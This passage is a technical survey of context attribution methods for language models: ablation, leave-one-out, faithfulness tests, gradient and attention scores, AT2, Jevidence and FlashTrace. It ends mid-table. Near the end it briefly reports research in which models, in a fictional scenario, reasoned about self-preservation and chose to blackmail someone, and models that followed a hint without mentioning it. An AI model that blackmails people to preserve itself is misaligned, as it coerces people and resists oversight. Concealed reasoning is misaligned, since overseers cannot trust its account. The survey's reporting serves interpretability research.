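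Huang and Chan (2026) go further in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, writing that Value Zeroing, which zeroes tokens' representations and measures the effect, should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that record probabilities. That is true only of the first removal. Suppose the "or" in the last toy model becomes "and", so that units 1 and 2 are both needed for the 0.7, and units 3 and 4 for the 0.3. The leave-one-out scores are then 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Removing units in that order gives a comprehensiveness of 0.85. Removing unit 3 straight after unit 1 gives the maximum, 0.925, because removing unit 2 has no further effect once unit 1 is gone.

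Circularity can also hide the effect of broken text on a model. If mask tokens themselves disrupt a model's output, a score based on masking will include that disruption, and a test based on masking will confirm the score. Edin and colleagues use the same masking operation to compute the scores of several methods and to test them. Testing with a different operation, such as deletion, would partly guard against this problem.

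### Would a person have picked the same text?

All of these tests measure faithfulness rather than plausibility, which is how well the highlights match what a person would have marked. Two recent studies measured how far faithfulness and plausibility diverge.

Basu and Chakraborty compared agreement with human explanations and faithfulness on pairs of sentences in which people had marked the words that justify the label. For each of three models, they measured the correlation between how much a method's highlights overlapped with the human ones and the result of a faithfulness test. The correlations were all between −0.04 and 0.04, so on this task, an explanation's agreement with the human one did not help predict whether it was faithful.

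Rezaee and colleagues gave models lists of about 15 short facts and asked for a biography. As a rough reference for plausibility, they matched the wording of each generated sentence to the facts. With Llama-3.1-8B, sentence-level leave-one-out's top choice was among the best matches 13% of the time, compared to 71% for their own method, a small network that predicts which sentences mattered. Leave-one-out still did slightly better than their method on the faithfulness test (0.123 against 0.108), so the plausibility results did not show which method was more faithful.

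### Why raw scores mislead across models

Researchers can't tell whether a new training method makes a model easier to explain by comparing its comprehensiveness with that of an older model. Edin and colleagues show why with a second additive model, whose weights are 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Ranking its units correctly gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90, compared to 0.75 for the first model. Both explanations are perfect, and the second result is higher only because that model relies mostly on one unit.

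Their correction finds the lowest and highest values that any removal order could reach for the same model and input, and rescales the result:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The range is 0.50 to 0.75 for the first model and 0.35 to 0.90 for the second, so both correct rankings now have a comprehensiveness of 1.

Trying every order is possible only for very short texts, since 12 words already have 479 million orders. For longer texts, beam search builds the order one unit at a time and keeps only the best few partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, but news articles required 1,000, possibly because some words in them affect the output only when several are removed together.

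The experiments used twelve classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and five datasets of reviews, news and sentence pairs. On short reviews, the highest possible value averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw result of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Normalization often changed which model looked easiest to explain. The rank correlation between raw and normalized results was as low as 0.25 on one dataset when comparing models, but always at least 0.81 when comparing attribution methods within one model.

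The raw values are therefore usually good enough for choosing between ablation and another method on a single model. The problem affects comparisons between models. Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that made such comparisons, including Hase and colleagues' study of out-of-distribution inputs.

### Comparing with random tokens

A raw result also doesn't show whether a method did better than chance. Basu and Chakraborty designed ICE, with its random selections of tokens, to answer this. It measures how much of the prediction survives when only the top-ranked tokens remain:

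retention = (score with only the top tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full input − score with empty input)

In ICE's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50, so the retention is 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79. ICE then repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the two words have higher retention than 46 of these sets, the win rate is 92%.

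The random sets go through the same intervention as the highlighted words, so any general reaction to broken text affects both. This makes the comparison fairer than a raw score, but it is still noisy for a single input. By their formula, a win rate of 92% has a p-value of (1 + 4) / 51, or about 0.10, which would not normally count as significant. They therefore averaged over 500 examples per dataset.

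Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores, but not ablation, on seven language models and four English datasets. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In one case, the gradient method highlighted "a" and "movie", which lost to every random set. They call such results anti-faithful. However, only two of the 18 were below 40%, so most were close to what random highlighting would achieve.

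ICE would be well suited to testing leave-one-out on documents with repeated facts. If all the copies of a fact score near zero, their ranking should be close to random, and this should be visible in the win rate.

### Controlling how much text remains

Huang and Chan found a flaw in two newer tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which are soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both tests remove tokens at random instead of in a fixed order. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, which ranges from 0 to 1, so high-scoring tokens usually remain. Soft-NC keeps each token with a probability of one minus its score, so high-scoring tokens are usually removed.

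Both tests then measure the distance D between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the removal. With D₀ as the distance when every token is blanked out, the formulas are

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC = D / D₀

and higher is better for both. The flaw is that a method with higher scores overall keeps more words in the Soft-NS test and removes more in the Soft-NC test, so it can do well on both without identifying the right words. On movie reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, purely random scores kept 80 words on average, while Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than every real method except the one that Huang and Chan had designed themselves, a gradient method called Grad-ELLM. Value Zeroing came last with 0.032.

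The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the scores average a target value π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. Their square roots (α = 0.5) are 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. All methods then keep the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

With the correction, Value Zeroing rose from last place to first or second in Soft-NS on movie reviews, depending on the model. The original test had penalized it mainly for giving most words low scores.

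The averages over five datasets are harder to interpret. With one of the two main models, Value Zeroing came third of nine on both corrected tests. With the other, it came fifth on Soft-NS and eighth on Soft-NC, behind random scores. The eighth place is largely due to BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Its Soft-NC values ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, while all the others were below 0.82, so it dominates the average. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing would have come first by a very small margin.

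Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC with both models, but Huang and Chan chose the best-performing number of layers for it on each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They had little or no advantage at lower values, where the high-scoring tokens are the main ones affected.

### How ablation ranks against other methods

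Ablation does not win most removal tests, even though the circularity might be expected to favor it. The clearest evidence comes from *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its method runs the model on the original input and on a version with all the scored tokens masked, then traces the difference in log-probability back to individual tokens. The paper compares this method with six others, including one called Perturbation. The table shows the result alongside three other comparisons.

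| Study | Ablation method | Models | Inputs | Result for ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chan | Value Zeroing | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Movie reviews, single sentences, passages with a question | First and second of nine on deletion, third and sixth on insertion |
| Rezaee and colleagues | Sentence leave-one-out | Llama-3.1-8B | Lists of about 15 facts | 0.123, against 0.149 for LIME and 0.108 for their own method |
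| Shilpika and colleagues | Occlusion | Six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters | Seven prompts of fewer than 50 words | Usually level with their own method or behind it |
| Liang and colleagues | Perturbation | Qwen3-8B | 1,243 retrieval, reasoning and mathematics problems | Fourth to sixth of seven on every task |

Ablation did best on short sentiment tasks. In Huang and Chan's deletion tests, which recorded how often the predicted label changed, Value Zeroing beat all four gradient methods on movie reviews and single sentences. On BoolQ it did worse than all four with both models. Its insertion score on BoolQ with Llama was 0.190, where lower is better, compared with 0.209 for random scores and 0.099 for DeepLIFT, a gradient method. Part of the difference may be that facts are more likely to repeat or depend on each other in a passage than in a single sentence.

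The gap was larger in Liang and colleagues' experiments. On a task that requires finding eight values hidden among distracting text, the deletion score was 0.35 for Perturbation and 0.12 for DeltaTrace (lower is better). On a task that requires following a variable through six assignments, the scores were 0.46 and 0.11. Perturbation also scored worse on all 13 tasks than two other methods that trace information through the network, FlashTrace and Information Flow Routes. If Perturbation removes one piece of text at a time, as its name suggests, interactions between pieces are a likely cause of its worse scores, because these tasks need several pieces of evidence together and the deletion test removes many tokens at once.

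Rezaee and colleagues' result is weaker evidence than it looks. They subtract what survives without the selected sentences from what survives with only those sentences. Each attribution method selects every sentence it scores as positive, so the number selected differs between methods, much as in the original Soft-NC and Soft-NS. A method that scored every sentence as positive would get close to the best possible result. The difference between leave-one-out and LIME may therefore partly reflect how many sentences each selected.

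Shilpika and colleagues tested their methods by replacing tokens, which is also how their own score works, so the test favors their method over occlusion, though probably only slightly. The test also used seven prompts, which is too few to rank the methods reliably.

Hardly any of these inputs were long. Edin and colleagues used at most 512 tokens, as did Basu and Chakraborty. The movie reviews in the Soft-NS test averaged about 160 words, an estimate based on how many words the random scores kept. The retrieval tasks in *DeltaTrace* are the closest to a real long document, because they hide a few relevant sentences among distractors. No study in the table tested leave-one-out on passages of a 16,000-token document, so these rankings are weak evidence of how faithful its scores are on long documents, where it needs the most compute.

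Value Zeroing was also slow, even on short texts. It took 45 seconds per movie review with Llama-3.1-8B, compared to 0.6 seconds for a simple gradient method and 0.3 seconds for attention weights.

### What the tests cost on long inputs

One reason for the lack of long inputs is that the tests need many evaluations of their own. The table applies each test to the earlier example of 160 passages and 16,000 tokens.

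| Procedure | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores | 161 |
| Deletion curve, one passage per step | 161 |
| Deletion curve in 20 steps | 21 |
| ICE with 50 random sets | 53 |
| Corrected Soft-NC at one output position | 287 |
| Limits for normalized AOPC, keeping five partial orders | About 129,000 |

Finding the limits for normalized AOPC with the 8-billion-parameter model would take more than three days on one A100 if masks kept every input at full length. Computing the leave-one-out scores takes under six minutes. Edin and colleagues needed about ten minutes per example for the far smaller BERT on inputs of 512 tokens.

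Researchers therefore remove tokens in groups. Yuan and colleagues, whose inputs combine images and text, divide the ranked tokens into at most 20 groups, following the procedure used for FlashTrace. Huang and Chan remove 5% of the tokens at a time. Both methods need only about 21 evaluations for any input length, but on long inputs they hide the most important differences.

With 160 passages, each of the 20 groups contains eight. If a single passage determines the answer, a method that ranks it first gets the same deletion score as one that ranks it eighth. In the earlier document of 2,000 sentences, the decisive sentence could be anywhere in the top 100 without changing the score, although a reader checking a citation would immediately notice the difference between first and hundredth place.

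Grouping also limits how low the deletion score can go. With 20 steps, the area under the curve is 0.025 even if the output falls to its minimum after the first step. Liang and colleagues report 0.0275 for DeltaTrace and 0.0331 for FlashTrace on HotpotQA. If they also used 20 steps, both methods scored close to the lowest possible value, and the test could hardly have distinguished them from a better method.

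Removing one sentence per step would not solve the problem, because averaging over so many steps also hides differences between rankings. Edin and colleagues suspect that most removals from a long text have no effect and so dilute the result. In the 2,000-sentence document, comprehensiveness would be 1.00 if the decisive sentence were ranked first and still 0.95 if it were ranked hundredth. In a four-sentence document, moving it from first to second would lower the result from 1.00 to 0.75.

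Uneven steps would be more informative for the same amount of computation. An analyst could remove the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 passages and then all 160, which takes nine removals and shows whether the decisive passage was ranked at the very top. The analyst should report each step's result separately, because the later steps would again dominate an average.

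## Do methods that need no ablation find the same text?

Some attribution methods score every unit from one or two passes over the full text, without removing any of it. Older methods use gradients or attention weights, and their scores can be far from the effects of removal. Two newer methods, AT2 and Jevidence, learn from earlier ablations which attention weights are reliable, and their scores are much closer to those effects.

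### Scores from gradients

A gradient score is based on how fast the output measure changes as a token's embedding starts to change. After a single forward pass, backpropagation computes this slope for every number in every token's embedding. A simple score for a unit is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes across all its tokens.

According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), people often consider gradients more faithful than attention because they track the model's sensitivity directly. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and removing a passage is a large one. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the function log(1 + eᶻ), which is almost flat when z is well below zero. Suppose z is −5 with a passage in place and 5 without it. The slope at −5 is about 0.007, so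 the gradient predicts a change of about 0.07, while the actual change is 5.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this saturation. Integrated Gradients reduces it by using slopes from many points, but this takes more passes and the result depends on the baseline. The same paper also describes shattering, in which a deep network's slopes fluctuate so quickly that the slope at a single point is mostly noise.

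Madsen and colleagues think gradients and removal each fail one of the two conditions they set for faithfulness. Gradient scores don't predict the effects of the changes people actually make, and removal creates inputs that the model never saw in training.

Gradients can still be useful. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tested three methods on 60 model failures by altering the tokens that each method ranked highest. Two of the methods used relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward and divides it among the inputs at each layer. These two led to a fix in all 60 cases, and the third, plain gradients, led to a fix in 58. But the gradient scores were more spread out, and in one example the highest scores went to largely irrelevant words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

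### Scores from attention

Attention scores take less compute than gradients because the model already calculates attention weights in its forward pass. The simplest version averages the attention from the response tokens to a unit over all layers and heads. AttriBoT's baselines showed that this works much better for some models than for others.

One reason is that attention weights are never negative. In the first museum example, the weekday closing time had a leave-one-out score of −0.12 because it supported the rival answer "six". The model would probably attend to that sentence, which would give the sentence a positive attention score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make a similar point about a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. It would probably attend to text relevant to both words, even though it writes only one.

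An attention weight also leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies, so a token with a high weight may contribute very little. Information can reach the answer token indirectly, through a word such as "it" rather than from the sentence that supplied the information.

Repeated text also makes attention scores less reliable. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) show in *AttnTrace* that when several passages each lead to the same output, the model's attention spreads across them, so each gets a lower score than a single passage would. To reduce this effect, they run the model on random subsets of the passages, where competing copies are less likely to appear together, but this brings back some of the repeated evaluations that using attention was supposed to avoid.

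### AT2 learns which heads to trust

Attention heads differ in how useful they are. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, a football report and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while two others attended mostly to unrelated text. Averaging all the heads mixes the useful ones with the rest.

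AT2 (short for Attribution with Attention), which they published in April 2025, gives every head its own weight and learns the weights from ablations:

1. Collect 2,000 training examples and have the model respond to each.
2. Make 32 altered versions of each input by blocking attention to a random half of the tokens, and record the log-odds of a sentence from the original response.
3. For each token in the unaltered input, record how much attention each head pays to it from that sentence.
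4. Choose the head weights so that the summed scores of the tokens left in each altered input correlate as closely as possible with the recorded log-odds.
5. For a new input, combine the attention weights using the learned head weights. This step needs no ablations.

The score of unit i is

sᵢ = Σₕ θₕ aᵢₕ

where aᵢₕ is the attention that head h pays to the unit and θₕ is the head's learned weight. ContextCite has to learn new weights for every document, but AT2's weights belong to the heads, so it can reuse them on any input to the same model. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies nearly the same recipe to regions of images.

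Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. Leave-one-out on 160 passages takes 161 per response, so AT2 uses fewer in total after about 400 responses. It starts saving time sooner if the training inputs are shorter than the documents the analyst wants to explain.

### How AT2 compares with ablation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three sets of questions about supplied text, using 400 examples from each. They measured how much the log-probability of the response fell when they removed the five highest-scoring units, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations.

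AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients. Surrogate models fitted separately to each example needed at least 32 ablations to match it. Training it on general instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself, and weights learned from single tokens also worked for sentences. Both tests remove text, and one uses the same kind of random ablation as AT2's training, so they favor AT2 over methods that never learned from ablations.

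Another experiment tested AT2 without relying on removal scores. The researchers used AT2 to choose which passages to keep for 4,000 HotpotQA questions, then had the model answer again from only those passages. The answers improved more than when a surrogate model with 32 ablations chose the passages.

AT2's stated limits come mostly from its use of attention. It adds up separate scores, so it can't represent interactions between tokens, such as two passages that are useful only together. With FlashAttention, AT2 has to recompute the attention weights, though it is still faster than a single forward pass. Wang and colleagues suggest in the AttnTrace paper that the most useful heads may differ between tasks, which would make weights learned on one task less reliable on another.

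### How Jevidence works

Jevidence, which Cheng and colleagues published in November 2026, adapts AT2 to classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers. Unlike AT2, which is meant to find text that influenced the model, Jevidence is meant to find text that is relevant to answering the question, whether or not it influenced the model.

It is a linear probe, meaning a simple weighted sum of numbers from inside the model. Training works as follows:

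1. Run leave-one-out on 44,747 questions and record how much each unit's removal lowers the probability of the model's chosen answer.
2. For each unit, record the attention it gets from each head at the last position of the prompt, and the average attention it gets at the few positions just before that.
3. Choose the weights so that, within each question, the weighted sums correlate as closely as possible with the leave-one-out scores.

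The training questions contain about 379,000 units, so step 1 takes roughly 424,000 evaluations for each model. Most of these evaluations are short because the median training input has only 197 tokens. The probe has only 256 to 768 weights for the eight main models. Once trained, it scores a new document during the pass that produces the answer, which adds only 2–7% to the median time on Gemma-based models.

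Cheng and colleagues tested Jevidence on the 3,279 questions with human-marked evidence described earlier, with at most 64 units per document. Their main measure is how often a method's top-ranked unit is one that people marked. A random ranking scores 9.9%. The table shows how this rate, averaged over eight models, rose as the team turned AT2 into Jevidence one change at a time.

| Version | Top unit is marked evidence |
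|---|---|
| AT2, using every layer with standard attention weights | 46.8% |
| Only layers in which tokens can attend to the whole input | 56.0% |
| Trained on single removals instead of random halves | 63.1% |
| Trained on probabilities instead of log-odds | 63.1% |
| Attention from the positions just before the last one | 83.5% |
| Attention averaged over those positions and the last one | 84.1% |
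| Separate weights for the last position and the earlier ones | 85.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from reading attention at the positions just before the last one, so the low starting figure isn't evidence that AT2 works badly in general. AT2 normally reads attention from the tokens of a written response, and these classifiers don't write one.

### Accuracy and speed

The table gives the same measure for two classifiers and for the general models they were built from. Jeff-1.1-Large was built from a model in Google's Gemma family, and Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B from one in the Qwen family.

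| Method | Jeff-1.1-Large | Gemma-4-31B | Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 90.3% | 88.9% | 85.1% | 77.9% |
| ContextCite, 128 ablations | 86.4% | 79.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 78.4% | 62.9% | 80.4% | 73.2% |
| AT2 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Attention from the last position | 15.6% | 16.6% | 23.5% | 16.2% |
| Attention from the last four positions | 76.4% | 80.9% | 12.6% | 13.5% |

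The last two rows show that the result depends heavily on the positions where attention is read. On Jeff-1.1-Large, adding three positions raises the result from 15.6% to 76.4% without any training, almost as high as leave-one-out. On both Qwen models, the same change lowers the result. Simple attention scores can be very good or nearly useless, and an analyst with no marked evidence may not be able to tell which.

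Jevidence is also much faster than ablation. On the Gemma-based models, leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence for the median question, and ContextCite took 68 to 88 times as long. Leave-one-out's average time was 45 to 49 times as long, a higher ratio than for the median because documents with many units need more evaluations. The gap should be larger for long documents, but the median test input had only 1,190 tokens and the longest about 8,200.

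ContextCite beat Jevidence on the two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models in the table. On Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B, its whole lead came from FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, where it got 96.6% and Jevidence got 69.3%. Jevidence would have reached 93.5% if it had averaged attention over seven earlier positions instead of eight. Cheng and colleagues had chosen eight using separate validation questions, but this did not prevent the problem.

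They also compared Jevidence with leave-one-out alone on 24 models. Jevidence was ahead on 20. The other four were all general Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters.

Locate, a tool from Perplexity, uses no ablation even in training, because it learns from examples in which the right text is already marked. On Perplexity's larger classifier, Locate's top choice was marked evidence 90.9% of the time, compared to 91.3% for Jevidence. On the smaller classifier, Locate scored 85.4% and Jevidence 89.2%. On both classifiers, Locate's top five choices included slightly more of the marked units than Jevidence's did. Cheng and colleagues chose Locate's best instructions using the test questions, which gave Locate a small advantage.

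### How can the probe beat the scores it learned from?

It seems odd that a probe trained only to predict leave-one-out scores should find marked evidence more often than those scores do. To explain this, Cheng and colleagues ran each classifier twice more per question, once without any of the marked units and once with only the marked units. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

- Removing a single marked unit lowers the probability of the answer by at least 0.05.
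- No single removal does this, but removing all the marked units together does.
- Removing all the marked units has little effect, but the marked units alone are enough for the answer, and removing the whole document changes it. The evidence is therefore also somewhere in the unmarked text.
- The remaining questions, most of which the model can answer without the document.

In the first group, Jevidence was 1.2 percentage points ahead of leave-one-out on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 points ahead on Gemma-4-31B. In the other three groups, it was 20 to 30 points ahead on Jeff-1.1-Large and 34 to 42 points ahead on Gemma-4-31B. Its advantage therefore comes mostly from duplicate evidence and from answers that didn't depend on the context, the two cases in which leave-one-out scores are close to zero.

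The probe can do this because it uses the same weights for every question. It presumably learns from single-source questions which heads attend to text that supports an answer. When the museum's Friday closing time appears twice, both leave-one-out scores are zero, but the same heads may still attend to both passages. With only 640 weights on Jeff-1.1-Large, the probe can't memorize which training passages scored zero because of a duplicate. Between 43% and 47% of its total weight is negative, so it subtracts the attention of some heads, which may be why adding up attention fails on some models.

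### Agreement with people is not faithfulness

The comparison measures plausibility, so it doesn't show that Jevidence is more faithful than leave-one-out. Cheng and colleagues write that Jevidence "still faithfully recovers marked evidence" where leave-one-out collapses, but this means its scores agree with the annotators. If a model answers from memory, the marked sentence may have had no influence. A high score for that sentence still helps a reader check the answer, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how the model reached it.

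Two of their other experiments show the difference. The first used questions that the model had answered incorrectly. On Gemma-4-12B, Jevidence's top unit was marked evidence for 85.1% of the 578 wrong answers, compared with 89.9% of the correct ones. The marked text supports the correct answer, so a faithful explanation of a wrong answer might well have pointed to other text.

In the second experiment, the model had to classify a proposed answer to a question about a financial report as correct or incorrect. The proposed answer was the true value, a wrong value or just the letter "x". Jevidence found the marked evidence about equally often in all three cases, while leave-one-out did much worse with the wrong value or the "x". Cheng and colleagues count Jevidence's consistency as robustness. But a model can reject "x" without using the report, so leave-one-out may have correctly given the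 relevant table row a low score because removing it didn't affect the model's output.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* helps explain the disagreement by distinguishing the contribution of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge in it. Ablation tests only whether the text contributed to the response.

Cheng and colleagues used a measure closer to faithfulness when they chose how many positions to read. They compared the effect of removing Jevidence's top-ranked unit with the largest effect of removing any unit. Leave-one-out ranks units by this effect, so it always gets a perfect result, which Jevidence can at best match.

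### What ablation still offers

Unlike gradient and attention methods, ablation doesn't need access to the model's internals, so analysts can also use it on commercial models. The scores are less precise if analysts can't get log-probabilities.

Ablation also works whatever the model's design, because deleting a passage removes it from every layer. Some layers in recent Qwen models use linear attention, which has no attention weights to read, so Jevidence uses only the 16 layers of Qwen3.6-27B that have them. The probe may miss evidence that passes through the other layers, which could partly explain its weaker results on these models.

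Ablation needs no training data, so it is ready to use on a new model or an unusual kind of document. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, trained a separate probe for every model they tested.

AT2 and Jevidence get their training targets from ablation. If a model reacts badly to the broken text that ablation produces, the targets include that reaction, and the predictor may learn some of it.

The two approaches also work well together. In the earlier example of 160 passages and 16,000 tokens, an analyst could use a predictor to choose five passages, then remove each one separately and finally all five together. Including the run on the unaltered input, this takes seven evaluations, or about 15 seconds instead of 5.8 minutes. Removing all five together can reveal a dependence on repeated facts that single removals miss. As with AttriBoT's pruning, this method can't recover a passage that the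 predictor ranked too low.

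## What changes when the input contains the model's own earlier text?

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and agents take many steps before the one an analyst wants to explain. By then, much of the input is text the model wrote itself. If the analyst removes a source passage but keeps the reasoning that quotes it, the information is still in the input, so the passage can get a score near zero.

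### Three scores for the same sentence

Suppose the model reads the four sentences about the Harbour Museum and writes "The Harbour Museum stays open until nine on Fridays" before answering "nine". The analyst removes sentence 3, which gives the Friday closing time, and can then measure three things. The probabilities are again invented.

| What the analyst measures | With sentence 3 | Without sentence 3 | Score |
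|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "nine" after the original reasoning | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the original reasoning and "nine" together | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 6.21 |
| Share of newly generated responses that answer "nine" | 0.97 | 0.03 | 3.48 |

The first score is tiny because the reasoning acts as a second copy of sentence 3. The score correctly shows that the model no longer needed the sentence once it had written the reasoning, but not where the reasoning came from.

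The second score treats the reasoning as part of the response. It still takes only one forward pass per unit and easily detects sentence 3, but it also gives high scores to text that affected only the wording. Removing sentence 1, which contains the museum's name, would make the words "Harbour Museum" in the reasoning much less likely, so sentence 1 would get a high score even if the answer stayed the same.

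For the third score, the model reasons again from the altered document. Of the three, only this one measures whether the model would still have reached the answer "nine", but it takes far more computation.

In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) measured how much answers depend on reasoning already in the input. With Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, removing the reasoning changed 44.8% of the answers, while removing all the evidence and keeping the reasoning changed 24.0%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%. Removing the reasoning had the larger effect in eight of the twelve main combinations of model and dataset, and three of the four exceptions involved models that often wrote no reasoning.

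They also had models reason from one version of the evidence, then swapped in a version that supported a different answer. When a model continued from its stored reasoning, it repeated the outdated conclusion 66% to 87% of the time. It followed the new evidence 30 to 61 percentage points more often when it received the reasoning as ordinary text in a separate request. A score computed with fixed reasoning therefore also depends on how the analyst feeds that reasoning back to the model.

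Deleting the sentences that quote a passage may not remove all of its influence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer. They chose 40 responses that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more of this reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so deleting any one sentence would rarely have undone it.

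### What it costs to generate the reasoning again

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of sentences in a model's reasoning by generating 100 new continuations with each sentence and 100 without it. The responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence of such a response would take about 30 million tokens if the continuations averaged about half the response's length.

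Regenerating the reasoning for every passage of an input takes even more computation. In the earlier example of 160 passages and 16,000 tokens, generating 100 new responses for each altered input and for the original would come to 68 million tokens. At 12 milliseconds per token, this would take one A100 more than nine days without batching. Scoring the original 4,208-token response with each passage removed would take about eight minutes.

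The 100 repetitions are necessary because reasoning models normally choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a model answers "nine" 75% of the time and the removed passage is irrelevant. If the analyst generates one response with the passage and one without it, there is a 37.5% chance that exactly one response will be "nine", and that difference could look like an effect of the passage.

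Even 100 responses leave a lot of noise. If about half of the answers are "nine", the difference between two sets of 100 has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 160 irrelevant passages, about eight would exceed that margin by chance. Always choosing the most likely token would avoid the randomness, but the analyst would see only one of the many ways the model might have reasoned.

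A faster procedure is to score every passage by the probability of the original reasoning and answer together, then regenerate responses only for the top three passages. Generating 100 responses for each of these and 100 for the original input would take just under six hours on one A100, or less with batching. The first step could miss a passage that is important only when the model's reasoning differs from the original.

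Removing a step of the reasoning raises another problem, because the model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. They applied this to reasoning in which models decided to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Removing sentences about self-preservation took about one to four attempts and barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had larger effects.

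### When earlier outputs are also inputs

An analyst who scores everything the model read has to decide whether its own earlier words count as inputs. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified five things, which Nguyen calls a contract:

- the model score, such as a log-probability;
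- what stays fixed;
- the output to explain;
- the process that generates the output;
- the features that are eligible for a score.

Nguyen tested the last choice on 120 short factual questions with Integrated Gradients. When all earlier tokens were eligible, the model's own answer tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens. Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to conclude from such a result that the prompt had little influence. The scores measure what helped the model predict the next token, and its own previous words are useful for that.

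With Integrated Gradients, holding the generated tokens fixed and scoring only the prompt changed nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens, because the method changes all the tokens it scores at once. Leave-one-out removes one unit at a time, so a passage gets the same score whether or not the reasoning is also scored. Excluding the reasoning from the scores doesn't help in the museum example, where sentence 3 would still score 0.01. The analyst has to explain a different output or let the model reason again.

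Nguyen also treats scoring the original response and generating a new one as different contracts, so a test of one shouldn't count as a test of the other. The framework has no rule for choosing between them. Its measurements come from answers of at most 16 tokens, and the model's own text could easily receive a larger share after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### FlashTrace

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (ICML 2026) presented FlashTrace, which traces an answer back through the reasoning to the input without removing any text. They began with one example in which a model had to follow a variable through several assignments. As the model's reasoning grew longer, the share of attribution that went to the reasoning rose from about 80% to over 90%. They also measured recovery, the fraction of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top 10% of the input.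 Recovery was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would recover 10% on average.

FlashTrace also addresses a cost problem. Many attribution methods explain one output token at a time, so the work for M output tokens and N tokens of context grows in proportion to M × N. (Leave-one-out with a fixed response avoids this.)

FlashTrace treats the whole output as one target. In an attention head, the contribution of token j to output token i is an attention weight αᵢⱼ multiplied by a vector vⱼ that doesn't depend on i. The total contribution to the output is therefore

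Σᵢ αᵢⱼvⱼ = vⱼ × Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

FlashTrace first adds up the weights, which are single numbers, and then does the slower vector computation only once. For vectors of length D, this reduces the work at each layer from about M × N × D operations to N × (M + D). The score measures how much smaller the output's combined representation would be without token j's contribution.

To get from the answer to the input, FlashTrace repeats the procedure:

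1. Score all the input and reasoning tokens by their contribution to the answer.
2. Make the reasoning the new target, weighting each of its tokens by its score from step 1.
3. Score the input tokens by their contribution to this new target.
4. Multiply the scores from step 3 by the share of attribution that the reasoning received in step 1, and add them to the input's scores from step 1.

Suppose that in the museum example, step 1 gives 5% to sentence 3, 5% to the rest of the document and 90% to the reasoning. If step 3 then gives 60% to sentence 3, its final score is 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.59.

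The table compares FlashTrace with leave-one-out by sentence, using Qwen3-8B and inputs of 1,024 tokens. A lower deletion score is better.

| Task | Recovery, leave-one-out | Recovery, FlashTrace | Deletion score, leave-one-out | Deletion score, FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find eight values for one key | 8% | 20% | 0.351 | 0.183 |
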